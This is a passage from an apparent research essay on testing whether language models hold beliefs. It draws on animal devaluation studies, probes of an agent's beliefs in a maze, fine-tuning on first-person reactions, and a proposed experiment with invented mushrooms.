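In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues trained rats on two levers that appeared in turn. After 15 sessions, rats that could earn food about every 90 seconds were still sensitive to devaluation, while those that could earn it every 15 seconds were not. But both groups were sensitive in a second experiment, which changed the total amount of food the rats received. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

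The evidence in people is weaker. A 2009 experiment found that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did, but three later studies failed to replicate this. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some apparent habits in those studies arose because the devaluation had failed. Those studies had devalued a snack by letting people eat their fill, but someone who is full may still want to earn snacks for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues made one outcome cost money instead. Among 107 students, the amount of training again made no difference, and most stopped working for the costly outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

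An animal experiment can fail in the same way. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe rats that had learned to press for sugar solution while hungry. Switching them from hunger to thirst changed their pressing only if they had already tasted the solution while thirsty. A researcher who tested rats without that experience might wrongly conclude that desire played no part in their pressing.

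Even an animal with a real habit may still know the outcome of its action. Bouton found that rats with a habit in one box became sensitive to devaluation again in a different box, or after receiving unexpected food. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found that extra practice biased people's responses made within about a second, but the bias mostly disappeared when they had about three seconds. A model that fails a test in the training format, or without time to reason, may likewise have information that it would use under other conditions.

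### Changing one fact

Experimenters can also change what an action achieves. In an experiment that Heyes and Dickinson describe, a pigeon had learned to peck at a light that signalled food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. When it stopped pecking, the light signalled food again, which made the bird resume pecking. A bird that pecked because it believed pecking brought food would have no reason to resume after getting food by not pecking.

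An animal that pecks at a sign of food seems to act sensibly in ordinary conditions, because evolution has fitted the behaviour to them. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that only unusual conditions can show whether the animal itself is acting on a belief. Likewise, when training has fitted a model's actions to its statements, only unusual conditions can show whether the model itself is acting on a belief.

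Suppose trainers have used rewards to make a model's recipes consistent with its warnings about mushrooms, and the model treats tinned chanterelles as safe. An observer then fine-tunes it on a notice recalling one brand because it contains a toxin. If the model believes the notice, it should drop that brand from a shopping list but keep the others, tell someone who has eaten it to call a doctor, and refuse to bet that a tin of it is safe.

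As with the missing pellets, the notice must not include examples of these responses, or the model could copy them. The observer should also ask the model directly about the brand, to check that it learned the notice. A model can learn new information without giving up the old information it contradicts, as Davidson and colleagues found when their models accepted both the old and the new version of a fact.

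Fine-tuning tests whether information the model has stored affects both its statements and its actions. Putting the notice in the prompt would be easier, but it would show only that the model can use information in its context.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Even if a model's statements and actions shift together, two separate internal changes could be responsible. One way to check is to estimate the model's beliefs without asking it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a small maze. They studied the model without any consistency training.

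The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid. At each step it saw the whole map as text, wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The main analysis covered 3,194 decisions. For comparison, the researchers also had the model choose a move for each map before reasoning.

To estimate its beliefs, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, these estimates gave a probability q(s) for each possible state s of the maze.

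The researchers also needed to know which states the model preferred. They fitted a value g to each state so that the model's own moves became as probable as possible under

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(g(T(s,a))\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(g(T(s,a'))\big)}$$

where T(s, a) is the state that results from move a. With these beliefs and values, the expected regret of a move is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\Big[\max_{a'}g(T(s,a'))\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

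Regret can be high because the model is unsure of its state or because it chooses badly given what it believes. Okcu and colleagues separate these by writing Δ = R + I, where

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

$$I=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\Big[\max_{a'}g(T(s,a'))\Big]-\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]$$

R is the *belief-action gap*, the value lost by not choosing the best move given the estimated beliefs. I is the value of knowing the state for certain.

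Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.6 that the agent is just left of the key and 0.4 that it is just below. Reaching the key is worth 10 and any other result is worth 0, so moving right has an expected value of 6 and moving up 4. If the agent moves up, R is 6 − 4 = 2. If it knew its position, it would always reach the key, so I is 10 − 6 = 4, and Δ is 6.

The table shows the averages before and after reasoning. The right-hand columns cover 762 decisions in states that the probes had not seen in training.

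| Quantity | All, before | All, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Uncertainty of decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Reasoning reduced the gap even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. In unseen states, the probes' top prediction of the agent's position was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. A sharper estimate of the agent's position therefore does not seem to explain why the model's moves became more consistent with its beliefs.

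This doesn't show that the model had less information about its position after reasoning. The probes read only the last three tokens before the reasoning or the last three before the move, and the information could have been elsewhere.

The fall in R is also open to doubt. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guesses among four moves. The researchers fitted them separately for the two conditions, so the raw figures may not be on the same scale. The share of regret that comes from the gap, which avoids this problem, falls from 69% to 46%. But because the values are fitted to the model's own moves, a better fit would also tend to make those moves look more reasonable.

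### Editing the reasoning and the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tested what controls the model's choice. They paired the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another and made the model choose immediately. On average, it gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that map 0.13 to 0.17.

Adding one sentence that named the model's second choice as correct also often switched the model's choice. It did so every time when the model had given less than 0.7 probability to the move it eventually made without the sentence, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

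Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers changed the activity at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a classifier could measure how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random pattern of equal size. Replacing all the activity at those tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

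These results show that the written reasoning strongly affects the move, but they are weaker evidence about belief. Probes can find the agent's position, which is unsurprising because the map is part of the prompt. Showing that this information works as a belief would require changing the decoded position and checking whether the move changes to suit it. The researchers' edits targeted the choice of move instead. They also had no edit known to work in this model, so they may have edited the wrong place.

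The study includes three cases in which information apparently failed to guide action. In each, the model moved into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These cases don't prove that the model had this information when it moved, because it may have worked it out only when asked.

R could still be a useful measure after consistency training because it doesn't use the model's statements. Training that only taught a model to describe its moves correctly would not directly reduce R.

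### When trained reactions spread

Another approach is to train one kind of response and see whether others change to fit. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In that theory, the psychiatrist Aaron Beck proposed that a person's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react, cope, remember and explain events.

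Researchers separately trained each of ten open models on six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. The training for each belief used about 340 brief reactions to everyday events. The researchers then tested the model on 60 situations that called for something other than a reaction, such as saying how it would cope or why something had happened. For each situation, they measured which of six replies the model gave the highest probability. Each reply expressed a different belief.

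After training, models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, from a starting average of 16.7%. When they chose a reply with the same positive or negative tone as the trained belief, it matched that exact belief 46 to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if training had shifted only the general tone. Training on emotionally neutral reactions did not reproduce the result.

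The researchers also predicted which belief would most affect each of several unrelated tasks. Two predictions held in all five sets of models. Models trained to seem worthless were less likely to state a need of their own, and models trained to seem incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know". On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" one. This difference was not in what they knew, since the two versions had similar accuracy when they couldn't abstain.

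Other effects, including those on confidence, persistence with hard problems and trust, followed the belief's positive or negative tone instead of its specific content. In one set, the "incapable" model rated its confidence 2.33 points lower than the "capable" one on a nine-point scale. This difference doesn't clearly support the theory, because the "worthless" model's rating was also lower than the "worthy" one's, by 2.44 points. In another task, models with positive beliefs were more willing to accept an unfavourable division, the opposite of the prediction.

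Training on one kind of response can produce a related pattern in responses it never targeted, but the model might simply have become more likely to produce certain replies in any situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. The models' judgements of other people also changed about as much as their judgements of themselves, which would be odd if they had learned a belief about themselves.

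The researchers didn't test how the models would respond to contrary evidence. Showing a model a long list of its correct answers should make it abstain less if it acts as though it believes it is incapable, but might not if it has a general preference for hesitant replies.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal that combines these methods. Researchers would invent 400 mushrooms, choose half at random to be poisonous and fine-tune a model on documents that describe them. Using invented mushrooms ensures that the model can't rely on what it learned about real ones. The researchers would then train three copies on warnings and recipes for 200 of the mushrooms:

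- The *self-matched* copy gets a reward when its recipes agree with its own warnings.
- The *other-matched* copy gets a reward when its recipes agree with the warnings of a second model. That model learned from documents with a different random choice of poisonous mushrooms.
- The *practice* copy writes as many warnings and recipes, with no reward for agreement.

The researchers would test the model on the other 200 mushrooms and on a task that training never used, placing orders with a wholesaler. They could also keep a whole domain out of training, such as invented cleaning products.

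The other-matched copy shows how much agreement on new mushrooms comes from general practice at matching outputs. This helps to estimate how likely agreement is when a model's own statements and actions aren't linked. The comparison is imperfect because this copy's training often rewards it for ignoring its own documents. The practice copy helps to show whether that has damaged the other-matched copy's performance.

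The first test introduces new documents stating that the chemistry of some test mushrooms is different from what the model had learned. The documents don't mention warnings, recipes or orders. The researchers then check the model's warnings, recipes and orders in fresh conversations, with and without written reasoning, and ask directly about the chemistry to confirm that the model learned the change.

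The second test changes the incentive, as devaluation does. In this test, a museum asks the model to order poisonous mushrooms to display behind glass. A model that has only learned to leave out anything it calls poisonous will leave them out, while one that can use the fact that they are poisonous for a new purpose will order them.

In the third test, researchers train a probe to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones using the model's internal activity as it reads neutral sentences about them. They then edit the activity the probe uses and check whether the warnings, recipes and museum orders change together. They should first find an edit that reliably changes some other response in the same model, so that a failure is easier to interpret.

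| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Warnings, recipes and orders all follow the new facts and incentives, and one internal edit changes all three | A shared internal state that works much like a belief |
| All three follow the new facts and incentives, but internal edits do nothing | Belief on a dispositional account, with the internal cause unknown |
| Warnings follow the new facts but recipes do not | Separate stores of information that training had matched |
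| Recipes follow the new facts, but the model won't order poisonous mushrooms for the museum | A fixed link between "poisonous" and leaving something out |
| The other-matched and practice copies do as well as the self-matched copy | No special effect of rewarding the model for agreeing with itself |
| Even direct answers about the chemistry stay the same | Nothing about belief, because the model did not learn the new facts |

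If a model refused to supply the museum, the researchers would need a further check, since it might have learned that the mushrooms are poisonous but refuse to order anything dangerous. They could ask it to choose which labelled jars to put behind the glass, or test a harmless property such as colour instead of poison.

The researchers would also have to keep the tests out of training. If they rewarded the model for choosing poisonous mushrooms for museums, they would need a new incentive to test whether it was using the fact.
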